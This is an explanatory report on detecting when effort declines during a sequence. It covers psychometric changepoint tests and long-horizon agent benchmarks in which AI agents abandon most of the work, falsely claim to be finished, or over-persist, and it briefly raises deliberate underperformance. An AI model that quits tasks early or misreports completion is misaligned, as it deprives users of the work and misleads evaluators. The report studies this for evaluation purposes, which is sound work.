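Giving the items in random order avoids the problem and makes the shuffling test exact, because if behaviour is constant and answers are independent, every order of right and wrong answers is equally likely. One session can still end with an unlucky run of hard items, so it is better to run several sessions in different orders. Repeating the items is easier with an AI system than with a pupil, who would remember the questions. Random ordering works only for separate items, not for the stages of a single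 long task.

### People who run out of time

Much of the work on changepoints in tests is about people who run short of time and start guessing. This produces a similar pattern of answers to boredom, though the cause is different. Yu and Cheng simulated 40-item tests in which some people guessed on the last 12 items, with a one-in-five chance of being right on each. At a 5% false positive rate, the likelihood-ratio test detected 63% of the guessers, and the best of the 15 statistics they compared detected 77%.

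Yu and Cheng then tried four of the statistics on 3,000 people who had taken a state assessment in Indiana with 30 multiple-choice questions. Each statistic flagged between 111 and 159 people for a possible late drop, but only 33 people were flagged by all four. About 150 of 3,000 people would pass a 5% threshold by chance alone, perhaps half with a drop and half with a rise. A large share of the flags may therefore be false, and Yu and Cheng recommend reviewing each case by hand, ideally with response times.

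Wallin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points and Its Application to Time Pressure*, estimate difficulty and changepoints together. In their model the probability that person *i* answers item *j* correctly is

*P* = *f*(*d*<sub>*j*</sub> + *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>) up to the person's changepoint

*P* = *f*(*d*<sub>*j*</sub> + *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*j*</sub>) after it

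Here *f* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is how easy the item is, *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the person's ability, *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is how strongly the item depends on ability, and *γ*<sub>*j*</sub> is a negative number that lowers the chance of success. The method works because people change at different items, so the answers of those still working normally at item 25 show how hard that item is. If everybody gave up after item 20, nobody could tell from their answers whether effort had dropped or the items had become harder.

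In simulated 30-item tests, the estimated changepoint was off by 2.1 items on average when changes could begin anywhere from item 15 onward, and by 1.1 when they could begin only from item 25 onward. The error is smaller partly because the later start leaves only six possible positions instead of 16.

Wallin and colleagues also fitted the model to 2,568 people who took the 28-item quantitative section of a high-stakes test. The best-fitting version placed changes in behaviour at item 19 or later. People with an estimated changepoint typically had less time left than the others. The model had not used timing data, so this independently supports time pressure as the cause. The researchers had no such check for another dataset, from a university mathematics placement test, and they note that some students may have underperformed on purpose to get into an easier course. The answers alone would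 not show whether a changepoint came from this or from time pressure.

Response times can also have a changepoint. Cheng and Shao (2022) argue for using them in *Application of Change Point Analysis of Response Time Data*, partly because times vary continuously while most answers are only right or wrong. A drop from 40 seconds to 4 is much more informative than a single wrong answer.

### CODERS: looking for the onset of carelessness in surveys

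Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, built a method for long questionnaires called CODERS, short for "careless onset detection in extensive rating-scale surveys". It scores every answer separately for inconsistency and repetitiveness, then searches both series of scores for a common changepoint. It doesn't need right answers, known question difficulties or a model of how careless people behave.

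The inconsistency score comes from an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. For a survey with 300 questions about 30 personality traits, the network compresses each person's 300 answers into 30 numbers and then rebuilds the 300 answers from those. Careful answers survive this fairly well, because ten questions about anxiety mostly repeat the same information. Random answers have no such structure, so the network rebuilds them badly. The *reconstruction error* for one answer is

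*RE* = ((*x* − *x̂*) / (*L* − 1))²

where *x* is the answer, *x̂* is the network's reconstruction and *L* is the number of options. On a five-point scale, an answer of 5 that the network rebuilds as 2 has an error of (3/4)², or 0.56. An answer of 4 that it rebuilds as 3.6 has an error of 0.01. One large error means little, since careful people sometimes give surprising answers, but a long stretch of them suggests a change.

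The repetitiveness score, LongStringPattern, extends the longstring index to patterns of more than one answer. Each answer gets the length of the longest repeating stretch it belongs to, or 1 if it belongs to none. In the sequence 4-2-1-3-1-3-1-3, the first two answers score 1 and the last six score 6, because the pair 1-3 occurs three times in a row. The algorithm tries every pattern length from one up to the number of answer options and keeps the highest score. It can detect a respondent who keeps repeating 1-2-3-4-5, whom both longstring and response variability miss.

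The last step is a test that the statisticians Xiaofeng Shao and Xianyang Zhang published in 2010 for data that arrive in sequence. For a single series of *p* scores and a possible changepoint at item *k*, it calculates

*D*(*k*) = [(*k* − 1)(*p* − *k* + 1) / *p*<sup>3/2</sup>] × (mean before item *k* − mean from item *k* onwards)

*T*(*k*) = *D*(*k*)² / *V*(*k*)

*D* measures the size of the jump. The factor in square brackets is largest in the middle of the series, so a difference that rests on a handful of scores at one end counts for less. *V* measures how much the scores drift within each of the two parts. To get the contribution of the part before *k*, cut that part at every possible item *i* and add up

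[*i*²(*k* − 1 − *i*)² / (*p*²(*k* − 1)²)] × (mean of items 1 to *i* − mean of items *i* + 1 to *k* − 1)²

The part from *k* onwards contributes a matching sum, computed backwards from the end of the series. A series that wanders up and down throughout has a large *V*, so it needs a bigger jump to trigger the test. With two scores per item, *D* becomes a list of two numbers, *V* becomes a two-by-two table, and *T*(*k*) = *D*ᵀ*V*<sup>−1</sup>*D*.

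This is called *self-normalisation*, because the scale for measuring the jump comes from the series itself. For long series, the critical values don't depend on how the scores are distributed, and they already allow for the search over all positions. With two scores, they are 117.7 for a 1% false positive rate and 192.5 for 0.1%, which are on a different scale from the 8 or 9 in the worked case. If the largest *T*(*k*) exceeds the critical value, CODERS reports that *k* as the onset of carelessness. In one of Welz and Alfons's illustrations, a simulated person answers at random from item 183, and the method puts the onset at item 181.

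### How well CODERS works on simulated people

Welz and Alfons tested the method on simulated surveys with 500 respondents and 300 items, modelled on real personality data, and repeated each simulation 100 times. Careless respondents answered carefully at first and became careless at a random point between items 30 and 270. From then on, a quarter of them answered at random, a quarter chose randomly between the two extreme options, a quarter kept ticking the same box and a quarter repeated a pattern.

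In this baseline setting, CODERS missed about 18% to 26% of the careless respondents, depending on the critical value. For those it detected, its estimate of the onset was off by two to three items on average. It rarely flagged careful respondents, but with a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate rose to about 3% when 60% of the sample was careless.

The miss rate varied widely with the kind of carelessness. CODERS caught nearly everyone who ticked the same box throughout or repeated a pattern, so almost all the misses came from the other half of the careless group. It missed more than half of those who answered at random. When random answering began early, between items 30 and 150, it missed about 75% even with the most lenient critical value, compared with about 32% when it began after the midpoint. Welz and Alfons suggest that the autoencoder needs plenty of careful answers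 to learn from. A simulated sample of only random answerers would have produced a much higher overall miss rate than 18% to 26%.

CODERS missed 85% to 95% of people who picked randomly among the three middle options, which careful people often choose too. Older indices also struggled to detect random answering and this middle-option version of it, so the difficulty may lie more in the data than in the method.

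None of these experiments involved AI systems. A language model that stopped trying might still give varied, plausible answers, which would be more like the hard cases than like a bored person ticking one box. The autoencoder learned from hundreds of respondents, so an evaluator with only one run of one system couldn't train it. Shao and Zhang's test doesn't need such training data and could in principle run on any measurement that an evaluator records at every step.

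### What CODERS found in real personality data

Welz and Alfons then returned to a well-known dataset that the researcher J. A. Johnson published in 2005. It holds the answers of 20,993 people who filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire online. Johnson had already removed 1,455 people for ticking the same box too often, so the dataset no longer included the cases that would have been easiest for CODERS to detect.

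CODERS flagged 181 people at the 0.1% level, 571 at 0.5% and 856 at 1%. Their estimated onsets averaged around item 145, close to the middle, and ranged from item 15 to item 294. Some of these flags must be false, because a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 210 of the 20,993 people even if nobody had changed. That is a quarter of the 856 flagged at that level. At the 0.1% level, the expected number is 21, so most of the 181 are probably people whose behaviour did change.

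CODERS mostly flagged different people from the older indices. At the 1% level, it flagged 10 of the 140 people flagged by personal reliability and 24 of the 284 flagged by psychometric antonyms. Chance alone would have produced overlaps of about 6 and 12. Welz and Alfons argue that the methods are complementary, because the older ones are meant to detect people who were careless overall, while CODERS is meant to detect a change. That is plausible, and their simulations support it, but nobody knows who in Johnson's sample was careless, so the small overlap could also mean that some of the methods are often wrong.

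In most of the flagged cases, reconstruction errors were low before the changepoint and high after it, as one would expect from people who lost interest. Other cases didn't fit this story:

- One person was erratic for the first 62 items and consistent from then on, which suggests someone who started carelessly and then settled down.
- Another repeated 5-5-3-3-3 until the changepoint at item 142 and then switched among similar patterns, so was probably careless all along.
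- A third went from erratic answers to long repeated patterns around item 58, swapping one kind of carelessness for another.

Someone therefore has to compare the parts of the evaluation before and after a changepoint to find out whether effort fell, rose or merely changed form.

### Slow declines, recoveries and short sequences

All of these tests work best when behaviour changes once and abruptly. Suppose that accuracy in the 40-item case fell steadily from 90% to 30% instead of collapsing after item 24. The overall rate would still be 60%, with about 15 right answers in the first half and 9 in the second. A split in the middle gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 3.8, well below the 8 or 9 that a search requires. If the statistic exceeded that threshold by chance, the reported changepoint would be misleading, since no single item marked the change.

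Yu and Cheng seem to have found the opposite, because the likelihood-ratio test did better on gradual declines than on sudden ones. When the change came around the middle of a 40-item test, it detected 82% of the gradual cases and 65% of the sudden ones. But their gradual decline is very steep, so the simulation is little evidence of how well the method detects slow ones. The decline multiplies the normal chance of success by (1 − *x*)<sup>*λ*</sup>, where *x* is the fraction of the test that has passed since the onset and *λ* is typically about 50. Two items into the decline, *x* is 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.08, so someone who was getting 80% right is down to about 6%. That is lower than the 20% success rate of those who suddenly start guessing, which probably explains why the gradual cases were easier to detect.

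Recovery makes the change even harder to detect. If the bad stretch in the worked case moves to the middle, the person gets 10 of the first 12 right, 4 of the next 16 and 10 of the last 12. The totals for good and bad stretches are unchanged, but a split at either edge of the bad stretch now gives a statistic of 4.2 instead of 14.2, because it groups the bad answers with good ones from one end. Welz and Alfons found the same weakness in CODERS, which missed nearly everyone who became careless and then recovered.

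Other models allow behaviour to change more than once. Hauenstein, Embretson and Kim (2024) explain in *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* that early changepoint models for tests allowed neither several changes nor a return to earlier behaviour. They also describe later models that use response times to follow people through several states. The model in *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data* (Zhang, Zhang and Lu, 2022) uses each answer and the time it took to estimate whether the person was working on the question or guessing rapidly. It estimates this separately for every answer, so a person can lapse and recover any number of times. The model is similar to effort-moderated scoring but more flexible, though like other such models it relies on assumptions about response times.

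Every method detects changes less reliably in short sequences. D'Angelo simulated tests in which a person's ability changed halfway through. The largest change was 3 units of log-odds, slightly bigger than the 2.7 in the worked case. The likelihood-ratio test detected 82% of changes of that size with 50 items, 68% with 40 and 35% with 20. D'Angelo's own test, which is simpler to compute, detected 42% with 20 items. When Welz and Alfons cut their survey to 60 items, CODERS missed 30% to 40% of careless respondents and caught very few who answered at random, although its onset estimates stayed accurate for those it caught. Finding no changepoint in 20 or 30 answers is therefore weak evidence of steady effort.

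### Detecting a change while it happens

The likelihood-ratio search and CODERS both work on a finished record, because they compare everything before a point with everything after it. An evaluator who wants to step in during a run needs a method that uses only what has happened so far. Repeating the full search after each new answer is not suitable, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

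The standard alternative is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which engineers developed to monitor factories. It keeps a running total of the residuals and resets it to zero whenever it would go above zero:

*C*<sub>*j*</sub> = min(0, *C*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + residual<sub>*j*</sub>)

Good performance keeps the total near zero, and a sustained run of unexpected failures lowers it until it crosses an alarm threshold. Small shortfalls also add up, so the method is useful for detecting modest shifts that are too small to see in any single answer.

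Suppose earlier testing had shown that the person in the worked case should get 80% of the items right. Each right answer then adds 0.2 to a running total, and each wrong one subtracts 0.8. Once accuracy falls to 25%, the total drops by 0.55 per item on average. The simplest of Yu and Cheng's alarm lines for a 40-item test is equivalent to about −5.2 on this scale, so the alarm would go off roughly ten items after the change, around item 34. A line closer to zero would detect the change sooner but also stop more runs in which nothing was wrong.

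Apart from that delay, live monitoring may lose little accuracy. Two of the CUSUM statistics in Yu and Cheng's comparison are identical except that one estimates ability from the answers so far and the other from the whole test. In the simulation with guessing on the last 12 of 40 items, the first detected 70% of the guessers and the second 75%. Both require the difficulty of every item, so a live monitor for an AI system would need those difficulties to be estimated before the run began.

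## What long benchmarks show about agents that stop early

Evaluators can measure an AI agent's effort more directly than a survey respondent's, because the harness logs every tool call and a program can check how much of the work is finished. Several long benchmarks now report these measurements, which show that agents often stop with most of the work undone, and far more often on longer tasks. The measurements give less information about why agents stop or when during a run their behaviour changed.

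### SkillHorizon: five sizes of task

The most detailed figures come from *SkillHorizon*, published in October 2026. Its 1,050 tasks take place in seven simulated businesses, including a finance department, a logistics network and a team that maintains technical documents. The tasks come in five sizes, up to 64,000, 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 or a million tokens, counting the scripted solution's tool calls and their results. A documentation task covers 6 to 10 pages at the smallest size and 52 to 105 at the largest. Five models attempted every task, for 5,250 runs in total: xAI's Grok 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

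Liu and colleagues scored each run on the share of individual goals the agent met (one correctly published page, for example) and on whether the whole task passed. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the average share of goals met fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. The whole-task success rate fell from 90.0% to 52.4% for Grok 4.6, the best of the five, and from 51.4% to 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Success rates would fall with length even if effort never changed, so how the failed runs ended is more informative. Of the 2,826 failures, 2,558 ended with the agent submitting a final answer, and only 169 ended because the agent ran out of tool calls. The harness told agents how many tool calls they had. They were very unlikely to finish by accident, because the harness asked whether they were sure after a final answer and ended the run only if they submitted again. The instructions let agents end an incomplete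 task if they explained what was unfinished and why, which may have encouraged stopping. But the same instructions applied at every size, so they can't by themselves explain why stopping became more common.

The table counts failed final answers that agents gave after meeting less than a quarter of the goals and using less than half of their allowance.

| Task size (tokens) | Failed final answers with both measurements | Under a quarter done, over half unused | Share of those failed answers | Share of all 1,050 runs |
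|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128,000 | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256,000 | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512,000 | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1 million | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The 54.0% is a share of failed runs only. Agents abandoned 36.3% of all large tasks, or slightly more, since 36 of the failed final answers at that size lacked one of the measurements. Either way, the number of abandoned runs rose sharply, from 5 to 381.

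The result doesn't depend much on the threshold for unused allowance. It is 54.0% when half the allowance must be unused, 58.9% when the threshold is 40%, and 47.5% when it is 60%. The allowance was also large enough for the work, since successful runs typically made about 1.1 times as many calls as the script, and the limit was up to 1.5 times as many.

However, some of these runs might have failed even if the agent had continued. An agent that stops after using 45% of its allowance on 20% of the goals would have needed more than twice its allowance to finish at that pace. It still stopped early, because it could have met more goals with the calls it had left.

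### Stopping near the start and stopping partway

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both stopped early on large tasks, but at very different points. The table describes their failed final answers.

| | 64,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: median share of goals met | 66.7% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini: median allowance unused | 18.1% | 44.7% | 96.1% |
| Gemini: under a quarter done, over half unused | 0% | 36.6% | 83.0% |
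| GPT: median share of goals met | 66.7% | 45.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT: median allowance unused | 8.7% | 14.5% | 53.9% |
| GPT: under a quarter done, over half unused | 0% | 3.0% | 48.1% |

On the largest tasks, Gemini typically gave up almost immediately, so a changepoint test would have little earlier work to compare with what came after. In the logistics business, it met 57.1% of goals on tasks of 256,000 tokens and 2.0% on tasks of 512,000. That looks more like a reaction to the size of the task than a decline in effort during it, though this is a guess from the scores.

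GPT-5.6 Sol typically used almost half of its allowance before it stopped, which is closer to an agent that works for a while and then quits. The other three models did this too. Gemini and GPT account for about 244 of the 381 cases at the largest size. The other three models account for the remaining 137 or so, which is about 41% of their 335 measured failures.

Some of the stopping may have been a reasonable response to a task the agent couldn't do. No model completed any research or factory task at the largest size. But Grok 4.6 completed every documentation task at every size, and 83.3% of the largest logistics tasks. In one of those logistics tasks, it arranged all 256 bookings over 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which returned errors. So long documentation and logistics tasks were feasible for at least one current model in the same harness.

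### The run that stopped at page 11

Liu and colleagues describe one of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on a documentation task that required 81 pages. The agent completed 11 pages using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts, then submitted a final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without using another tool, and the run ended.

A rough calculation suggests that the agent had enough attempts left to finish. It had used about 15.6 attempts per page, so the remaining 70 pages would have taken about 1,095 more at the same rate, and it had 1,543 left. Later pages could have taken more attempts, because they draw on more of the earlier ones and a late change can force the agent to revise pages it has already published. But the agent had already completed the routine 11 times, and it is much the same for each page: fetch the current versions of the pages it depends on, run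 a supplied script, send the result for review, publish it and update a tracker.

This run rules out two possible causes of a late drop. The agent hadn't used up its allowance, and compaction hadn't discarded anything, because the run ended before the first summary. The growing context could still have affected the agent in other ways. A habit of finishing too soon or a deliberate decision to underperform would also fit, although nothing in the published account points to the latter.

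An older case looks similar but is less clear. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, tested agents on 108 office and technical tasks in a benchmark also known as Toolathlon. One task was to analyse the pop charts of the 1940s and fill in a spreadsheet page for each year. An agent running Grok Code Fast 1 completed 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for 1941 to 1949, and declared the task done after 66 turns, although the instructions had warned that declaring it done would end the task. The researchers call this "laziness", but the benchmark allowed only 100 turns. At 66 turns a year the agent would have needed 660, so it could not have finished without working much faster, though it could probably have done another year or two.

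*The Tool Decathlon* also suggests that stopping early may explain why tasks that took more turns were not always harder for models. The researchers sorted tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns models took. Success rates were generally lower in the groups with more turns, but they differed little between the middle and longest groups, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one. The researchers conclude that the number of steps isn't the only source of difficulty and that models may be ending tasks before they have explored enough. They did not measure how often this happened, and their sorting may have hidden it, because quitting early lowers a task's turn count and could have put some demanding tasks in the groups with fewer turns.

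### Hidden ability in a different harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks, ten of each size, in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. They kept the model, the requested reasoning level and the allowances the same as before.

| | Main harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9 (18%) | 42 (84%) |
| Failed final answers | 38 | 8 |
| Allowance exhausted | 3 | 0 |

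Models don't complete tasks like these by luck, so the 42 successes show that the model could do the work and that the 18% result underestimated its ability. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance, and the main harness did far too little of it. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't handle long financial workflows.

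The comparison can't show what made the difference, because three things changed at once. In the main harness, the model had to write its actions in a set format and work through an interface built around written procedures, while in Codex it called the business operations directly. The requests also reached the model through a different provider route, and Codex has its own compaction method. Any one of these changes, or a combination of them, could account for most of the improvement. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions of the experiment, or 400 runs on the same 50 tasks.

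The result also doesn't prove that Codex stopped the model from giving up. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol met an average of 85.8% to 93.7% of its goals on finance tasks, depending on task size, but completed only one of 90 tasks at the three largest sizes. Even with an average of 85.8%, at most 19% of runs can have met less than a quarter of their goals. So in finance, the model usually did most of the individual jobs but didn't deliver an acceptable whole. Some of those failures may still have involved stopping early, such as by skipping the last reviews. But abandoning most of the work, as in the 81-page task, was uncommon in finance, and the researchers didn't report a Codex comparison for the businesses where it was common.

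### Compaction and lost information

At first sight, the results of *SkillHorizon* suggest that compaction helps, even though it is an obvious possible cause when performance drops late in a run. Runs with at least one compaction met 71.3% of their goals and completed 41.1% of tasks, while runs without any met 37.0% and completed 23.4%. The paper compared runs within groups that had the same model, business and task size, so the difference isn't simply due to stronger models having longer runs.

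The comparison still doesn't show that compaction helps, because a run reaches compaction only if the agent keeps working long enough to fill its context. Runs with compaction averaged 1,159 tool calls, and runs without it averaged 303. An agent that quits after 172 calls is counted among the runs without compaction because it quit. Liu and colleagues make the same point and do not claim that compaction improves performance.

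They also made a narrower comparison that avoids most of this problem. In 1,518 runs, they looked only at steps that came after a compaction and needed a result from earlier in the run. They compared steps where the full result was still in the agent's context with steps where compaction had removed it and the agent hadn't retrieved it, matching steps within the same run and for the same kind of operation.

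| | Earlier result still in context | Earlier result removed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first check | 84.5% | 77.2% |
| Passed eventually | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Extra checks per goal | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Steps that needed a result no longer in the context failed more often at first, but the agents repaired most of those failures with more checking. The effect varied a lot between businesses. In documentation, 87.3% of steps passed the first check when the result was still in the context and 67.6% when it wasn't, while in research there was almost no difference. This fits the idea that lost information makes later work slower and less reliable. But this wasn't an experiment, and results that have dropped out of the context are usually older, so the steps that need them may be harder for other reasons.

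The comparison also leaves out any step that the agent never attempted, so it would not show whether losing information leads agents to abandon the remaining work. A cleaner test would pause a run and continue it twice from the same point, once with the full history and once with a summary.

### Running out of time and finishing too soon

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, most failed runs timed out. The benchmark gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks, with a 90-minute limit on each. It scores each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and only 6.4% of runs reached the passing score of 0.95. Of the failed runs, 518 timed out, 124 ended because the agent declared itself finished, and the rest crashed. These counts cover 660 failures, but the benchmark's other figures imply 732, so the shares given earlier (79% timeouts and 19% voluntary endings) are approximate.

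In *SkillHorizon*, by contrast, agents ended about 90% of the failed runs themselves. This doesn't necessarily mean that its agents were more inclined to quit, because the limits were so different. A run that hits a 90-minute limit doesn't show whether the agent would have quit at minute 100. Rates of voluntary stopping are therefore comparable between benchmarks only if their limits are similar.

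In 14 of the 124 voluntary endings, the agent had already earned at least 0.75. The researchers call these "false finishes". Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They had done most of the work but had not checked it well enough to find the remaining faults. Checking was difficult because, on many tasks, the visible tests covered only file formats and a few simple examples, while most of the credit depended on hidden tests. An agent could pass every visible test and reasonably believe it had finished. The other 110 endings came at lower scores. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged only 0.11 on the runs it ended itself, so it was stopping with nearly all the work still to do.

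*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit. Unlike in the earlier version, when an agent claims to have finished, the harness checks the work and sends the agent back to continue if it doesn't pass. Across all models, 92% of the claims to have finished came in runs that never passed. A single failed run can contain dozens of claims, so this doesn't mean that 92% of runs included a false one. On tasks they never solved, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 claims to have finished and MiniMax M3 averaged 58.

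GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed to be finished after 7 minutes, but its median time to solve a task was 24 minutes. An ordinary evaluation would have ended the run at that first claim, and the agent would probably have failed some of the tasks it went on to solve. Sending an agent back also helps it, because it then knows that something is still wrong. The scores in the new version therefore measure what agents can do when someone else checks their work, and overstate what they would achieve if they had to judge for themselves when to stop.

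Many agents benefited from the extra time. Li and colleagues ran the tests every 30 minutes as well as at the end, and the average score rose from 0.29 at the first check to 0.43 at the end. Of 693 runs they followed from the 30-minute check, 267 gained more than 0.05 afterwards, and 60 later passed. Even among runs that never passed, every model's average score was higher after three hours than after one. Agents that continue for hours do not generally stop making progress, at least when the harness prevents them from ending the run early.

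### Agents that keep working past a good solution

An agent that keeps working can also lower its score. Li and colleagues found 65 runs whose final score was more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most were in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position or overwrite a correct result, and 54 of the 65 ran until the time limit. On a graph of scores, such a run looks as if the agent stopped trying, even though its log shows that it kept working.

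In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) produced both too little and too much persistence in the same model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate recordings of a stronger agent at work. Each version learned from the same recordings, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens depending on the version. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a command-line benchmark.

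The version trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop after something went wrong. On a task to extract data from a website, it sometimes identified the fault but treated it as acceptable. Total successes rose from 78 with the shortest recordings to 111 with 12,000 tokens, then levelled off at 110 with 16,000. The longest recordings helped most on tasks where the agent had to recover from failure. On one task to repair a broken build of an old Fortran program, successes rose from three in eight with 12,000 tokens to seven in eight with 16,000.

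On the website task, the version trained on 8,000 tokens succeeded in all eight attempts and the 16,000-token version in only five. In several of its failures, the 16,000-token version wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either kept making corrections or introduced an error that broke the program. The researchers call this "over-persistence". Their examples are more convincing than the counts, because if the two versions were equally good and had 13 successes between them, the 8,000-token version would still succeed in all eight attempts about one time in ten by chance.

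Still, the experiment changed only the length of the training examples, so it is good evidence that training can affect how long an agent persists. It does not show whether something similar explains early stopping in commercial models. The over-persistence also suggests that preventing agents from stopping during an evaluation might help them finish some tasks but spoil others they had already completed.

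### What the end of a run leaves out

These benchmarks mostly compare short tasks with long ones and record each run's final state. The results can show that agents stop early more often on long tasks, but they seldom show whether the agents' work got worse before they stopped.

Suppose two agents each have 800 tool calls for an 80-page task, and both quit after 320 calls with 20 pages done. The first agent took 16 calls for every page. The second took 8 calls for each of its first 15 pages and 40 for each of the last five. The second agent's work deteriorated before it quit, while the first agent's stayed steady. Both runs would look the same in the *SkillHorizon* figures, with 25% of the goals met and 60% of the tool calls unused.

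Liu and colleagues logged every call, so they could separate these cases, but their published analysis groups results by task size. Their closest measure of effort within a run is what agents did after a goal failed a check. Agents never rechecked 5.4% of failed goals on the smallest tasks and 10.1% on the largest. They also rarely kept trying through many attempts. On the largest tasks, 24.7% of failed goals remained unresolved after fewer than seven further checks, and only 2.3% after seven. These figures suggest that agents follow up fewer of their failures on long tasks. They don't show whether agents follow up less at the end of a run than at the beginning, and a goal that fails just before an agent quits will go unchecked in any case.

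The half-hourly checks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* are a partial exception, because they follow the same run over time. But a three-hour run has only about six of them, and the changepoint tests described earlier performed poorly even with 20 observations. The checks also measure cumulative work, so a half hour without progress could mean that the agent was idle or that it was working hard on a bug it couldn't fix. It may mean very little for a slow model such as Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, which took 141 seconds per step and so completed only about 13 steps in 30 minutes.

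Li and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the agents' commands. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower, and runs with more file editing tended to score higher. These counts helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones, but among the 800 runs that used all three hours and still failed, the counts didn't reliably indicate which agents had made more progress.

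## Whether an agent's activity record reveals a decline during the run

An evaluator could use an agent's step-by-step log to judge whether a run will fail, whether the agent's behaviour has changed, or whether the agent has reduced its effort. These questions can have different answers. An agent may fail because the task is too hard for it, even if its effort stays constant. An agent that moves from reading code to editing it has changed its behaviour without reducing its effort. An agent that reduces its effort by skipping its last few checks may still pass. Most research so far is about predicting failure, which is the easiest of the three to study because predictions can be checked against the final grade.

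### Agent versions of the human indicators

Each of the main indicators of careless responding has a rough equivalent for agents. These pairings are mostly inferences from research on people.

| Indicator in people | Possible measure for an agent |
|---|---|
| Response time per question | Reasoning tokens, tool calls or checks per unit of work |
| Consistent answers to similar questions | Agreement between answers to repeated or reworded subtasks |
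| Long runs of identical answers | Near-identical outputs for different inputs |
| Attention checks | Planted subtasks with known answers |

Clock time is a poor measure of an agent's effort because it also depends on how busy the servers are and how quickly each tool responds. Token and tool-call counts avoid that problem, but they are meaningful only per unit of work, such as a page published or a file reviewed. Even then, a fall may reflect growing skill. Suppose an agent processes 40 invoices, using 12 tool calls on each of the first 20 and 6 on each of the rest. If its accuracy stays at 95%, it has probably become more efficient, perhaps by writing a script that does half the job. If accuracy falls to 70% and the missing calls are the ones that checked the totals, reduced effort becomes more plausible. Similarly, fast answers in an exam suggest guessing only when accuracy is also poor.

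Consistency is the only indicator in the table that a researcher has deliberately carried over from surveys to language models. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution: a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then reordered the options, changed their layout in the prompt, or asked which options were *not* the main contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the answers changed, and the larger models were more stable. In the rarer categories, about half of the answers that matched the experts' labels were unreliable in this way.

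Each question in that experiment stood alone, so a long run did not cause the inconsistency. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often an agent contradicts itself early in a run before treating late contradictions as a warning. If 15% of repeated subtasks normally get a different answer, 20 repeats late in a run should produce about three disagreements, and the probability of eight or more by chance is below 1%. This comparison requires the early and late repeats to be equally hard, since Li argues that models are most sensitive to wording when they are unsure of the answer. If the agent's earlier answer is still in the context, the agent may copy it and look consistent. If compaction has removed that answer, consistency may drop even though the agent is working as carefully as before.

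Templated outputs are even more ambiguous. An agent that sends the same reply to 50 different complaints has probably not read them, but one that writes "no errors found" about 50 files may be right every time, and good programmers reuse code deliberately. Varied outputs aren't proof of effort either, since a language model can easily word the same empty comment in 50 ways. The output should change when the input requires it to, which an evaluator can test by putting an obvious error in one of the files.

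### Why a rising number of turns is ambiguous

An increase in activity can be as hard to interpret as a decrease. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on command-line tasks, rewarding it for each automated check that its work passed. During training, its average number of turns per run (a turn is roughly one message with its tool call) doubled from 10.4 to about 20.7 and then levelled off. Its success rate on a separate benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, so the researchers concluded that the extra turns were productive. But they had seen turn counts grow out of control in experiments with a smaller model, and warn that this kind of reward can encourage a model to prolong its runs.

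When they evaluated the finished model, the benefit of the extra turns depended heavily on the difficulty of the task.

| | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns per run | 31.5 | 94.4 |
| Medium tasks solved | 58% | 78% |
| Hard tasks solved | 30% | 33% |

T1 used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time on six tasks that it failed. GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks, although it had more generous settings. Someone who measured effort by counting turns would conclude that T1 was trying much harder, but Yang and colleagues describe its search as inefficient.

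These figures compare models and stages of training, but an evaluator would have the same difficulty within a single run. If an agent goes from 15 turns per page to 40, it may be checking more carefully, working on harder pages or repeating the same steps. If turns increase but progress doesn't, the evaluator has reason to read the log, which will usually show whether the agent was trying new approaches or repeating old ones.

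### Planted checks and models that recognise tests

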